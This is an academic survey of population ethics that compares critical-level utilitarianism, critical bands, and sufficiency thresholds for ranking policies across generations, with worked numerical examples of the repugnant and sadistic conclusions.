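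Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) show in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* that avoiding impossibility results requires stronger assumptions about the available welfare information when the population can vary than when it is fixed. They propose using norms to supply the extra information by limiting which sets of welfare numbers we consider. If the norm is the neutral life, we consider only sets that assign 0 to neutral lives.

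Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, doubts that the norm avoids the measurement problem, because it isn't clear how imposing a norm differs from assuming a more informative scale, or what justifies choosing one norm over another. This seems right, and it applies to a floor as much as to a neutral level. Calling 10 "enough" doesn't create a common standard unless people in different generations can really be at the same level.

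The need for norms still weakens the information argument for level-blindness. Many long-term policies, including public-health and infrastructure projects, change the size of the population. To evaluate them by total welfare, a utilitarian has to know where neutral lives lie on each generation's scale. If nobody can know that about people three centuries from now, total utilitarianism can't rank these policies either. A floor at 10 does require more information, because it needs a second benchmark.

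Income alone can't provide the benchmarks, so anyone who sets a floor in money has to say what the money buys. In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (1997), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson examine methods that rank outcomes by people's money incomes and give the same ranking whatever the prices. Doubling all prices and incomes leaves everyone's real situation unchanged, so multiplying all incomes by the same number can never change such a ranking. If adding someone with an income of 20,000 to a population where everyone has 40,000 makes things neither better nor worse, the same must hold for adding someone with 200 to a population where everyone has 400, even at the original prices, when 200 may not buy a life worth living. They prove that every method of this kind either counts some additions of lives not worth living as improvements or counts every added life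 as bad, however good it is.

### Preferences, needs and capabilities

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known sceptical argument, that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless. Roberts replies that some comparisons are easier to understand than others. We understand what it means for one person to be better off than another, but "three times as well off" is obscure. This makes the simplest kind of floor easier to defend, because applying it only requires judging whether a life is worse than a benchmark life.

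We can understand a welfare comparison without having evidence for it. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that people's choices alone can't establish how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. People who aren't born yet haven't made any choices, so we lack even that evidence about them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman published a more specific challenge in 1995, aimed at the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) includes a machine-written summary of it that Hausman has called accurate. If preferences are only ordinal, we can say that someone is at the top of their own ranking, at the bottom or somewhere between, but we can't compare two people who are both in the middle. Counting the options ranked below each person's position doesn't help, because how we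 divide up options is arbitrary, and there are infinitely many once we include gambles.

Hausman argues that if preferences are cardinal and have a best and worst point, there is exactly one correct method of comparing welfare between people, the zero-one rule. It sets each person's worst conceivable outcome at 0 and their best at 1. On this view, two people at their best outcomes must be equally well off, because neither has any preference left to satisfy. The rule strangely implies that people who can imagine greater bliss are worse off. Hausman takes this as a reason to reject the preference view of welfare.

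Even stranger, a floor applied across generations can treat two people with the same life differently. Suppose the floor is 0.3 and someone today has a life at 0.4. A descendant with the same life and the same capacity for enjoyment, but who can conceive of much better lives, might place it at 0.2. The descendant would then fall below the floor despite having everything the ancestor had.

In the 1996 reply *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the zero-one rule fails. Weintraub adds that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories. Even if Hausman is right, we may still be able to compare how healthy, free or miserable two people are.

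A floor doesn't have to use preference satisfaction, or any kind of welfare. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers 2002) says that the numbers a rule combines could instead summarise people's "doings and beings", their life expectancy or their opportunities. Basic needs are one alternative, and we can forecast whether a future population will have enough food, clean water and protection from heat without knowing its tastes. But a list of needs leaves out much of what makes a life good. Someone in a well-run prison can be healthy and well fed, and a floor is very low if a whole society of people living like that would meet it.

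In Sen's approach, functionings are the things that people do or are, such as being nourished or taking part in public life, and capabilities are their opportunities for these. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting has the opportunity to eat. Blackorby and colleagues suggest that functionings and capabilities could be combined into an index of advantage for each person, and the usual aggregation rules would then apply to that index. Building the index requires deciding, for example, how much mobility makes up for a lack of education, and setting a zero and a threshold specific to the index. Setting a separate minimum for each capability avoids trading one for another, but gives every generation more ways to fall short.

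Capabilities have a practical advantage over welfare in decisions about the distant future. The present generation can leave behind a stable climate, working institutions and usable knowledge, but it has little control over whether people centuries later use them well. Defenders of a welfare floor can fairly answer that opportunities matter because of the lives they make possible. They could use capabilities as evidence of welfare without equating the two.

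Roberts describes another way to estimate levels, which economists call money-metric utility. We choose a benchmark situation, such as good health in a mild climate, and ask what income there would leave a person as well off as they actually are. An income of 50,000 in dangerous heat might be equivalent to 8,000 in the benchmark, which would fall below a floor of 10,000. This method puts non-monetary harms on an absolute scale. To use it for future people, we have to guess how they would trade income against heat. We also have to assume that people with equal benchmark incomes have equal welfare.

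### One threshold over centuries

Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, notes that a sufficiency view has a heavier burden when it covers different generations than when it covers only people alive together, because its thresholds must be valid for all of those generations. Timmer quotes Daniel Petz, who requires thresholds to be "valid for different generations in the future and consistent over time-scales". Petz adds that growing uncertainty about future people's characteristics and interests limits how specific a threshold can be.

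Changing needs are the easiest difficulty to handle. A person looking for work in 1900 could manage without a telephone, while someone without any phone or internet access today is at a serious disadvantage. The ability to find work and stay in touch with others is still important, but it now requires different goods. We can therefore define a fixed threshold by what people are able to do, and update the list of goods they need to do it.

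Suppose "enough" means enough by the standards of one's own time, and the threshold rises from 10 for the first generation to 35 for the third. A first generation at 11 then has enough, while a third generation at 30 doesn't. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, we would have to take welfare from the people at 11 to help the people at 30, at least until the first generation fell to its own threshold of 10. This is a good reason to reject thresholds that change between generations, even if relative poverty matters within each one.

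Another problem is that people adapt to hardship. If the third generation grows up with little freedom and constant heat, its members may still report being satisfied. A measure based on reported satisfaction could put them at 12 instead of 4, and B would then pass. A capability measure would still count the opportunities they have lost. But it could overstate the harm, because people who have never seen snow and don't miss it may be no worse off for being unable to ski. People may report the same satisfaction whether or not the lost opportunities made them worse off, so we need a theory of welfare to tell the two cases apart.

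High thresholds are especially unreliable because we don't know future people's tastes. Robert Huseby's threshold, one of the higher ones Timmer mentions, is the level of welfare at which a person is content, and we know little about what would make people content in 2400. Freedom from deprivation is a better candidate. Timmer argues that it is a strong standard for comparing generations because many competing theories of justice already give it a fundamental role. Those theories could still all be wrong about the future, but human beings would have to change greatly before starvation or untreated illness stopped being bad for them.

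The reply that rough comparisons are enough near destitution relies on partial comparability. In Sen's example, which Roberts quotes, we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, without an exact scale for anyone's welfare. On Sen's cautious method, we consider every set of welfare numbers that fits the evidence, and rank two outcomes only if every set gives the same ranking. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, instead uses an incomplete ranking of people's physical and psychological states, and finds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the choice considerably.

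The same method works for a floor. Suppose the evidence puts the third generation's welfare between 1 and 8 under B and between 20 and 40 under A, and reasonable people place the floor anywhere from 9 to 12. Suppose also that the other two generations are safely above the floor under both policies. Every combination of estimate and floor then puts B below the floor and A above it. If the estimate for B runs from 1 to 14, some combinations put the third generation above the floor, and a cautious method is inconclusive.

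Rough comparisons therefore support a low floor much better than a high one. They are least useful for a generation close to the floor, where absolute priority depends most on precision. If our best estimate of a generation's welfare is 9.9, with a margin of error of 0.5, we can't tell whether its claim outweighs every gain above the floor or has no special priority.

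## Critical levels for adding lives

To rank policies that change how many people will live, we need a view about when an extra life makes an outcome better. Under total utilitarianism, any life above 0 does. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, can require more. If we write α for the critical level, an outcome u with n people has this score:

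V(u) = (u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α)

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), the same score appears as total welfare minus α times the number of people.

### What a critical level doesn't protect

The second way of writing the score shows why α drops out when two outcomes contain the same number of people, as it did with policies A and B.

Even when the number of people changes, α gives no special protection to anyone who exists either way. Suppose α is 10, and a policy lowers one person's welfare from 50 to 4 and creates a new person at 57. The first change lowers the score by 46 and the second raises it by 47, so the outcome is better by 1. A defender of a floor at 10 would object that someone has dropped below it, but in the critical-level score that drop is an ordinary loss, which a slightly larger gain can outweigh.

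The main argument for using the same α for every population relies on existence independence, a stronger form of separability. It requires that adding the same people to two outcomes never changes how the outcomes compare. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 12 to the population of Norway is an improvement. We can add the population of Peru to both outcomes and then remove the Norwegians from both. The ranking stays the same, so adding that person to Peru is an improvement too. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, uses this reasoning to show that any welfare level that is critical for one population is critical for all of them.

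In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) derive critical-level rules from an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. They find that their framework does not allow discounting the welfare of later people.

If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, the critical level is the existing population's average rather than a fixed level, so adding a miserable person to an even more miserable population counts as an improvement. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives the example of ten people at 10 each. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so ranking by the average favours adding the person whose life isn't worth living.

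### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Ten billion people at welfare level 50 have a total welfare of 500 billion, the same as 500 billion people at level 1. Total utilitarianism implies that adding one more person at level 1 to the larger population makes it better than the smaller one. This is the repugnant conclusion, and it follows however well off the smaller population is, because enough barely good lives always add up to a greater total.

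If α is 10, the ten billion people contribute 40 each, or 400 billion in total. Each person at welfare level 1 contributes −9, so adding more of them lowers the total. Critical-level utilitarianism therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion.

Suppose the critical level is 10 and we must add either 100 people at 5 or 10 people at −30. The 100 people score −5 each, for a total of −500, and the 10 people score −40 each, for a total of −400. The method therefore ranks adding ten people whose lives are far worse than no experience at all above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion.

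A smaller α doesn't avoid this problem, as long as it is positive. People at α/2 have lives worth living, but each of them lowers the score by α/2, so enough of them will cause a larger loss than the miserable lives do, however large that loss is. With α at 10, it takes 81 people at 5 to score lower than the ten people at −30. With α at 0.01, the ten people score −300.1, and it takes 60,021 people at 0.005 to score lower.

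Defenders can reply that the method doesn't imply that we should create miserable people, only that both additions are bad and creating the miserable people is less bad. That's true, but it doesn't explain why adding a hundred people who are glad to be alive should be worse. If adding one life at 5 makes the world slightly worse, adding enough such lives must be worse than adding any fixed amount of misery. The disagreement is therefore about whether adding a life worth living can make the world worse.

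A milder repugnant conclusion remains just above the critical level. People at 10.01 contribute 0.01 each, so a little over 40 trillion of them have a higher total value than ten billion people at 50. Whether this matters depends on whether people at 10 have enough. If they do, the result is much easier to accept than one that favors a world of lives at 1.

Bossert and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson about complete rankings that use total welfare to compare populations of the same size. It shows that, given a mild assumption about trade-offs involving one person, every such ranking leads to at least one of the two conclusions.

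Sakamoto shows that a complete ranking can avoid both if it isn't utilitarian. The ranking satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, and never treats a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as making things worse. Its score has two parts. One rises with total welfare (or a transformed total) but never exceeds a ceiling. The other is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is 0 if anyone's welfare is 0 or less.

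The drawback appears when we add one neutral life to a very happy population. If the capped part lies between 0 and 1 for good lives, ten billion people at 50 score between 50 and 51. Adding one person at 0 lowers the score to at most 1, and no improvement in everyone else's lives can bring it back above 50. Yet adding a second person at 0, or a billion more, changes nothing. Sakamoto proves that, given continuity and two weak assumptions about equality and efficiency, any view that avoids both the sadistic and repugnant conclusions must imply that in some cases no amount of extra welfare for the others can make up for adding one person at 0.

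### Leaving some additions unranked

Many people doubt that there is one exact level at which an extra life starts to count as an improvement. The philosopher John Broome wrote in his 2004 book *Weighing Lives* that we intuitively think "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral", and that this holds for a range of welfare levels. Adding a miserable life is still bad, and adding a wonderful one may be good.

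"Neutral" can't mean "equally good" here. If adding Cain at 3 and adding him at 5 were each exactly as good as not adding him, they would be equally good. But Cain is better off at 5 and nobody else is affected, so strong Pareto ranks that outcome higher. The alternative is to say that some outcomes with different numbers of people are not ranked against each other.

Blackorby and Donaldson replaced the single critical level with an interval in 1992, after Broome objected that a single level is hard to identify and justify. The interval is now usually called a critical band. One outcome is at least as good as another with a different population size only if it scores at least as high for every critical level in the band. Outcomes with the same population size are still ranked by total welfare.

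Suppose the band of critical levels runs from 0 to 10. Adding a person at welfare level 5 raises the score by 5 if we use 0 and lowers it by 5 if we use 10, so the addition makes the outcome neither better, worse, nor equally good. Adding a person at 12 improves the outcome on every level in the band, and adding a person at −1 worsens it on all of them.

This band avoids both conclusions above. A huge population at 1 is never better than ten billion people at 50, because it scores lower at a critical level of 10. But if it has more than 500 billion members, it isn't worse either, because it scores higher at a critical level of 0. Adding 100 people at 5 and adding 10 people at −30 are also unranked, so the band gives no reason to prefer the good lives to the bad ones.

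*The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) shows that the interval that defines a band can differ from the set of levels at which an addition is unranked. Adding someone at exactly 10 ties at the critical level of 10 and scores higher at all the others, so it counts as an improvement. By the same reasoning, adding someone at exactly 0 makes the outcome worse. A closely related rule, critical-range utilitarianism, counts one outcome as better only if it scores strictly higher at every level. If the range includes its endpoints, additions at 0 and 10 are unranked too. Philosophers had often treated the two rules as equivalent.

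### Thresholds that depend on numbers

A band leaves outcomes unranked by consulting many critical levels. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert and colleagues use one critical level and require a large enough lead instead. For an outcome u with n people and an outcome v with m people, u is at least as good as v if

[(u₁ − α) + … + (uₙ − α)] − [(v₁ − α) + … + (vₘ − α)] ≥ h(|n − m|)

The function h gives the required lead for each difference in population size. (Some versions require a lead strictly greater than h.) Since h(0) = 0, outcomes with the same number of people are always ranked by total welfare. To keep the ranking transitive, the lead required for a difference of five people can't exceed the sum of the leads required for differences of two and three.

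A proportional threshold sets h(k) = βk, so the required lead grows with the number of extra people. Under the version of the rule above, this threshold is equivalent to a critical band from α − β to α + β. Setting both α and β to 5 gives the band from 0 to 10.

A constant threshold requires the same lead, δ, whatever the difference in population size. Adding k people at the same welfare level is then unranked if that level is within δ/k of α. With α at 5 and δ at 50, adding one person is unranked anywhere between −45 and 55. For ten people the interval runs from 0 to 10, and for a thousand people from 4.95 to 5.05. This fits the idea that small differences are hard to judge and large ones are clear. But it also has the unattractive implication that creating one person with a terrible life at −40 doesn't count as making things worse.

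The two kinds of rule also respond differently to copying. If we replace each outcome with a hundred copies of itself, a proportional threshold leaves the ranking unchanged. Under a constant threshold, a pair that was unranked may become ranked, because the lead is a hundred times larger but the required lead is the same.

Bossert and colleagues test these rules against the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and the mere-addition principle. Under that principle, adding people with lives worth living never makes an outcome worse if nobody else is affected. The results are easiest to follow by looking at the unranked interval, which extends h(k)/k on either side of α:

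- To satisfy mere addition, the interval must reach down to 0 or below for every number of added people.
- To avoid the sadistic conclusion, it must include 0 or have 0 as an endpoint for every number.
- To avoid the repugnant conclusion, its upper end must stay above some fixed positive level for every number.

The last condition is stricter than the published theorem in one respect. Under the theorem, any positive threshold is sufficient when α is 0, which would include a constant one. But with a large enough population, the lead in total welfare exceeds any constant threshold. If α is 0 and δ is 50, ten people at level 50 have a total of 500, and 551 people at level 1 have 551. The larger population leads by 51, which is more than δ, so it ranks higher. The same happens at any other positive levels if the larger population is big enough.

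| Rule | Avoids the repugnant conclusion | Avoids the sadistic conclusion | Satisfies mere addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism (α = 0) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single critical level (α = 10) | Yes | No | No |
| Critical band from 0 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant threshold (α = 5, δ = 50) | Yes | No | No |
| Constant threshold (α = 0, δ = 50) | No | Yes | Yes |

No constant threshold passes all three tests. A rule can pass only if the lead it requires grows at least in proportion to the difference in population, so outcomes with very different population sizes can remain unranked even when a great deal of welfare is at stake.

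### Broome's objections and Rabinowicz's reply

Broome eventually gave up the neutrality intuition, mainly because unranked additions can cancel out harms. Suppose Adam's welfare is 3 and Eve's is 4, and a change lowers Eve to 3 and adds Cain at 3. Eve's loss is bad and Cain's existence is supposed to be neutral, so the change should be bad. But with the band from 0 to 10, the two outcomes are unranked. Broome calls this greedy neutrality.

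The same thing can happen with much larger losses. Under policy A, three generations have 30 each. Treating each generation as one person again, suppose another policy leaves all three at 4 and adds twenty more people at 4. If the critical level is 0, the totals are 90 for A and 92 for the alternative; if it is 10, they are 60 and −138. The outcomes are therefore unranked, even though everyone who exists under both policies has 4 instead of 30 under the alternative. A defender of a floor at 10 would find this worse than the result of using a single critical level of 10, which ranks A higher.

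Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". If a neutral change leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then combining it with a bad change should be bad. But adding Cain is neutral only in the weaker sense that the new world is neither better nor worse than the old one, without being equally good. A change that is neutral in this sense may well offset a loss.

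This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make the results more useful for decisions. Global warming will harm many people and also change how many people exist. Broome finds it "incredible" that global warming might not be bad on the whole. Rabinowicz points out that Broome's own theory has a similar difficulty. Broome believes in one critical level whose exact location is indeterminate, so in many such cases it is indeterminate which outcome is better.

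Broome also argues that there can be no band if its boundaries are vague. Near the upper end of such a band, it would be indeterminate whether adding someone makes the world better, but clear that it doesn't make the world worse. Broome holds that this is impossible, because if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Erik Carlson offers a counterexample with two philosophers who are equally good in every other respect, but only one of whom speaks well. If it is indeterminate whether speaking well counts towards being a good philosopher, it is indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher. But the skilled speaker is certainly not worse, so Broome's principle looks false.

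Broome still objects that nothing explains why adding a life should produce an unranked outcome, since familiar cases of incomparability involve a clash between different values, such as loyalty to family and loyalty to country. Rabinowicz says one outcome is better than another when we are required to prefer it. Each critical level in the band then gives a permissible way to order worlds. One person may reasonably prefer adding a life only if its welfare reaches 8, while another sets the level at 2, so for a life between those levels neither preference is required.

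Rabinowicz also suggests applying the band to personal value. There may be a range of lives that are neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. If only lives above that range are good for the people who live them, adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because even a barely good life is well above a bad one. The proposal depends on comparing a life with never existing, which Broome prefers not to do.

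### Small differences and enormous populations

Thornley argues that a single critical level, wherever it is set, makes trivial differences in welfare decisive. If the level is 10, slightly more pain from a hangnail could lower a life from 10.01 to 9.99. Yet one life at 10.01 is better than any number of lives at 9.99. Enough lives at 10.01 are also better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough lives at 9.99 are worse than any population of awful ones.

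A band softens the break, since enough lives just below 10 are now unranked against a life just above it, rather than worse. But no number of them can be better. Thornley compares lives that contain only a minute of dreamless sleep and a few seconds of happiness. If the upper end of the band falls between one and two seconds of happiness, no number of lives with one second is better than a single life with two. This is hard to believe, because a billion of the one-second lives contain far more happiness and no suffering.

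Thornley also gives a sharper version of Broome's greediness objection. Suppose one world has ten billion people at 50 and a trillion more at 1, while a second has ten billion people at −50. Everyone in the first world has a life worth living, and nobody in the second does. With a critical level of 0, the first world scores 1,500 billion and the second −500 billion. With a critical level of 10, the first scores −8,600 billion and the second −600 billion. Because the order reverses, the band from 0 to 10 leaves the two worlds unranked. Rabinowicz's distinction between two kinds of neutrality explains how this can happen, but a method for choosing between futures should be able to rank the first world higher.

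Critical bands also account for only some cases of incomparability. Thornley describes a turbulent life of great highs and lows and a drab life of potatoes and background music. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good, because adding ketchup to the drab life doesn't make it better than the turbulent one. Critical bands can't explain this, since they assign each life a single number and rank equal-sized populations by the sum of those numbers.

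Thornley proposes instead that often no exact amount of a good makes up for a given amount of a bad. Lives and populations can then be incomparable because they mix goods and bads differently. A short life with some happiness and no suffering involves no such trade-off, so there is no need to treat it as neutral. The proposal fits the ketchup case better than a band does, but it requires more information about each life than a single welfare number.

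### Gambling on who exists

Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, argue against bands from cases involving risk. Imagine two coin tosses that determine who will live, with everyone who exists at 5:

- In the first, heads creates Ann, Ben and Cal, and tails creates only Ann.
- In the second, heads creates Ann and Ben, and tails creates Ann and Cal.

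Ann is certain to exist under either toss, and Ben and Cal each have a one-half chance of existing. Everyone has the same prospects under both tosses, so the tosses seem equally good. If we raise Ann's welfare to 5.1 when the first toss lands heads, the first toss becomes better.

Yet with the band from 0 to 10, each outcome of the first toss is unranked against each outcome of the second, because their populations differ by one person. The first toss is better even though none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the second. A principle called Negative Dominance rules this out. Lederman and colleagues prove that adding it to their other axioms reduces the band to a single critical level. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses a similar principle against many other kinds of incomplete ranking.

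A defender of bands can reject Negative Dominance. The expected number of people is two under both tosses, so the critical level cancels out, and the improved toss ranks higher at every level in the band. That seems a good enough reason to call it better, even if none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the other toss. The argument from Negative Dominance makes bands harder to accept but doesn't refute them.

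### How many generations?

In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, Nakano and Nishimura (2024) use a critical level in a model where a planner chooses how many generations a family line or society lasts. Each generation adds the logarithm of its consumption to the planner's total. Consumption is scaled so that a generation consuming 1 is exactly at the critical level and adds zero.

In the simplest version, the planner has a stock of 150 units that doesn't grow, and future welfare isn't discounted. If n generations share the stock equally, the score is n × log(150/n). This is highest at n = 150/e, or about 55 generations with consumption of about 2.7 each. Adding generations forever would drive consumption towards zero and the score towards minus infinity.

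Productivity can determine whether the best line of generations ever ends. With a discount factor of 0.992 per generation, the best line is endless if each unit of capital produces 1.012 units in the next period, but ends after 59 generations if each unit produces only 1.005.

Nakano and Nishimura interpret a planned end as a way to avoid creating lives below the critical level. That fits the case of an endless line living on a fixed stock, but it doesn't explain why the planner stops at 55 generations. A hundred generations could each consume 1.5, which is safely above the critical level. They would score about 41, compared with a score of 55 for the shorter line, because the extra generations add less than the others lose by sharing. The planner is weighing the number of generations against their living standards, and the critical level affects how the two are weighed.

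### Endless futures

If there are infinitely many generations, we can compare critical-level scores using running totals. Kohei Kamaga developed this approach in 2016 for streams that list the welfare of every person in each generation, so generations can differ in size. The catching-up version compares running totals of each person's welfare minus the critical level (u − α), instead of welfare alone (u).

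Suppose each generation in one future contains 10 people at welfare level 50, and each generation in another contains 1,000 people at level 1. If the critical level α is 0, the larger population adds 1,000 per generation and the smaller one adds 500, so the larger ranks higher. If α is 10, the smaller population adds 400 per generation and the larger one loses 9,000. A positive critical level therefore avoids an endless version of the repugnant conclusion, but a level of 10 also makes a future worse if every generation gains an extra person at level 5.

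*Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga 2017) combines critical levels with leximin. To compare populations of different sizes, we add imaginary people at the critical level α to the smaller one until the numbers match. This avoids the sadistic conclusion. Leximin compares the worst off first, so it ranks 100 people at 5 above 10 people at −30. Kamaga shows that rules of this kind avoid the endless repugnant conclusion if and only if α is positive.

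The leximin version has a corresponding drawback just above the critical level. With α at 10, it ranks eleven people at 10.1 above ten people at 50, because adding one imaginary person at 10 to the smaller group makes that group's lowest level 10. Under critical-level utilitarianism, it would take more than 4,000 people at 10.1 to outrank the ten at 50. The same comparison works in an endless future if every generation has these numbers.

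## Sufficiency thresholds with absolute priority

With a critical level of 10, a policy can still push someone from 50 down to 4, as long as another person gains slightly more. Defenders of a sufficiency threshold want to rule this out. They think there is a level θ (10 in the examples here) at which a person has enough, and that people below it have priority. The oldest way to give them priority is to count how many people have enough, but many defenders of thresholds now reject it.

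### Counting the people who have enough

In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the doctrine of sufficiency as an alternative to the belief that economic equality matters in itself. He thought poverty is bad because poor people have bad lives, and that it would be just as bad if nobody were rich. When there isn't enough for everyone, he recommended maximising the number of people who have enough.

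One of Frankfurt's cases makes it look sensible to give absolute priority to bringing people up to a sufficiency threshold. Ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If they share the units equally, each gets four and everyone dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people lets those eight survive.

Applied to welfare, the headcount rule ranks policy A (30, 30, 30) above policy B (60, 40, 4), because three generations have enough under A and only two under B. But raising the third generation under B from 4 to 9 without making the others worse off would not count as an improvement, because still only two generations would have enough. The rule also ranks (10, 10, 10) and (30, 30, 30) as equally good. It therefore violates strong Pareto, and even the weaker principle that an outcome is better if everybody gains.

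The headcount rule can also favour taking from the worst off. In an example from Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, with the numbers here multiplied by 20, the two outcomes are (7.5, 5, 20) and (12.5, 0, 20). Moving from the first to the second takes 5 from the person at 5 and gives it to the person at 7.5. Two people then have enough instead of one, so the headcount rule ranks the second outcome higher. A government that followed the rule would start by helping people just below the line, and might do so by taking what the poorest have. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, point out that even some defenders of sufficiency, such as Robert Huseby, oppose using the headcount to guide redistribution.

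Frankfurt's case doesn't require a headcount if we measure shortfalls in welfare, because ten deaths are a much larger shortfall than two. Measured in units of the resource, the total shortfall is 10 whether ten people lack one unit each or two people lack five, but a person with four units dies just as a person with none does. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, describe a dispute about such "lifeboat" cases. Hun Chung argued that sufficiency views get them wrong even without a headcount, and Ben Davies replied that these views can get them right by considering the size of the benefits.

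### Axioms for the headcount

Alcantud and colleagues worked out which principles lead to the headcount rule. They consider a fixed group of people whose welfare runs from 0 to 1, and four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if nobody is worse off in one outcome than in another, it is at least as good.
- Separability: people who have the same welfare in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.
- Prioritarian threshold: there is a level β, between 0 and 1, such that an outcome with everyone at β is better than any outcome where one person is below β and all the others share a common level, however high.
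- Absolute individual improvement: if one outcome is better than another and we raise someone in it to 1, it remains at least as good as the other, whatever level we give that person there.

A complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four if and only if it counts the people at or above a threshold.

The fourth axiom is the hardest to accept. Total welfare ranks (0.9, 0.1) above (0.3, 0.6), by 1.0 to 0.9. If the first person's welfare rises to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.8 in the second, the totals become 1.1 and 1.4, so the ranking reverses. This reversal seems reasonable because the first person now has only 0.2 at stake while the second still has 0.5, but the axiom forbids it.

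It also explains why there can be only one threshold. Suppose 0.5 and 0.7 were both thresholds for three people. Then (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would be better than (0.7, 0.7, 0), because the third person in the second outcome is below 0.5. If we raise the third person to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.7 in the second, the fourth axiom implies that (0.5, 0.5, 1) is at least as good as (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). But if 0.7 is a threshold, (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) must be better, because two people in (0.5, 0.5, 1) are below 0.7.

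Alcantud and colleagues say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable should reject the headcount, and they don't present the axioms as a defence of it. They also derive the rule using a liberal principle called noninterference in place of monotonicity and the fourth axiom. Suppose society prefers one outcome to another, and then a single person gains in both or loses in both. Under noninterference, society shouldn't switch to preferring the other outcome if that person is still better off in the one it preferred. Mariotti and Veneziani had already proved that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both noninterference and weak Pareto only if one person's welfare always prevails. So if we break the headcount's ties in favour of gains for everyone, we have to give up noninterference.

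### Deriving the threshold

The prioritarian threshold axiom assumes that some threshold exists. Chambers and Ye (2023) instead derive one in *Haves and Have-Nots*. They rank ways of distributing goods such as food and clean water, without assigning anyone a welfare number. Their main axiom, sufficientarian judgment, applies when everybody starts with the same bundle of goods. If changing Alice's bundle makes society worse, no further change to Bob's bundle can make society better.

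Combined with anonymity and separability, this axiom divides all bundles into at most two grades. To see why, suppose there were three, called good, middling and poor.

1. Everyone has a middling bundle. Alice's becomes poor, which makes society worse.
2. By sufficientarian judgment, upgrading Bob from middling to good is now no improvement.
3. By separability, the value of Bob's upgrade doesn't depend on what Alice has. Since good bundles rank above middling ones, it is an improvement, which contradicts the second step.

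If there are just two grades and everyone's claims are interchangeable, only the number of people in the higher grade can matter. The theorem allows the higher grade to be any set of bundles, including the empty set, in which case all distributions are equally good. A monotonicity axiom is needed to ensure that someone who has enough would still have enough with more food.

The threshold depends on how strong sufficientarian judgment is. In a weaker version that Chambers and Ye also consider, Bob's gain can partly make up for Alice's loss, but never fully. For two people, the rankings that satisfy this version and the other axioms are forms of leximin, which can have any number of grades. So someone who believes only that Bob's gain can't fully make up for Alice's loss doesn't need a threshold. To derive one from these axioms, they have to believe that Bob's gain counts for nothing, which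 is a much less attractive belief.

### Crisp's threshold of compassion

Roger Crisp's proposal keeps the threshold but considers how much people gain. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) argues against valuing equality in itself, since that would give us a reason to prefer everyone having 9 to one group having 99 and another 100. Crisp also argues against giving absolute priority to whoever is worst off. In one example, one person is at 8.9, a thousand people are at 9.1 and another thousand are at 100. Absolute priority would require raising the one person to 9 even if we could instead raise the thousand at 9.1 to 100. Crisp compares this to giving a chocolate to someone in serious pain instead of relieving a thousand others whose pain is almost as bad.

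Crisp concludes that any priority for the badly off must depend on how many people benefit and by how much. But he thinks this priority should stop at some level of welfare. In his example, the rich in Beverly Hills have no stronger claim to fine wine than the super-rich. Crisp appeals to an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people whose lives are going badly, and sets the threshold where that compassion runs out. Benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority. Among those people, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it and the worse off they are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority.

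With the threshold at 10 in the chocolate case, the total shortfall starts at 901.1. The chocolate reduces it to 901, and helping the thousand reduces it to 1.1. The headcount rule also favours helping the thousand, but only because they reach the threshold. If help could raise them only to 9.9, the headcount would not improve, even though the total shortfall would drop by 800.

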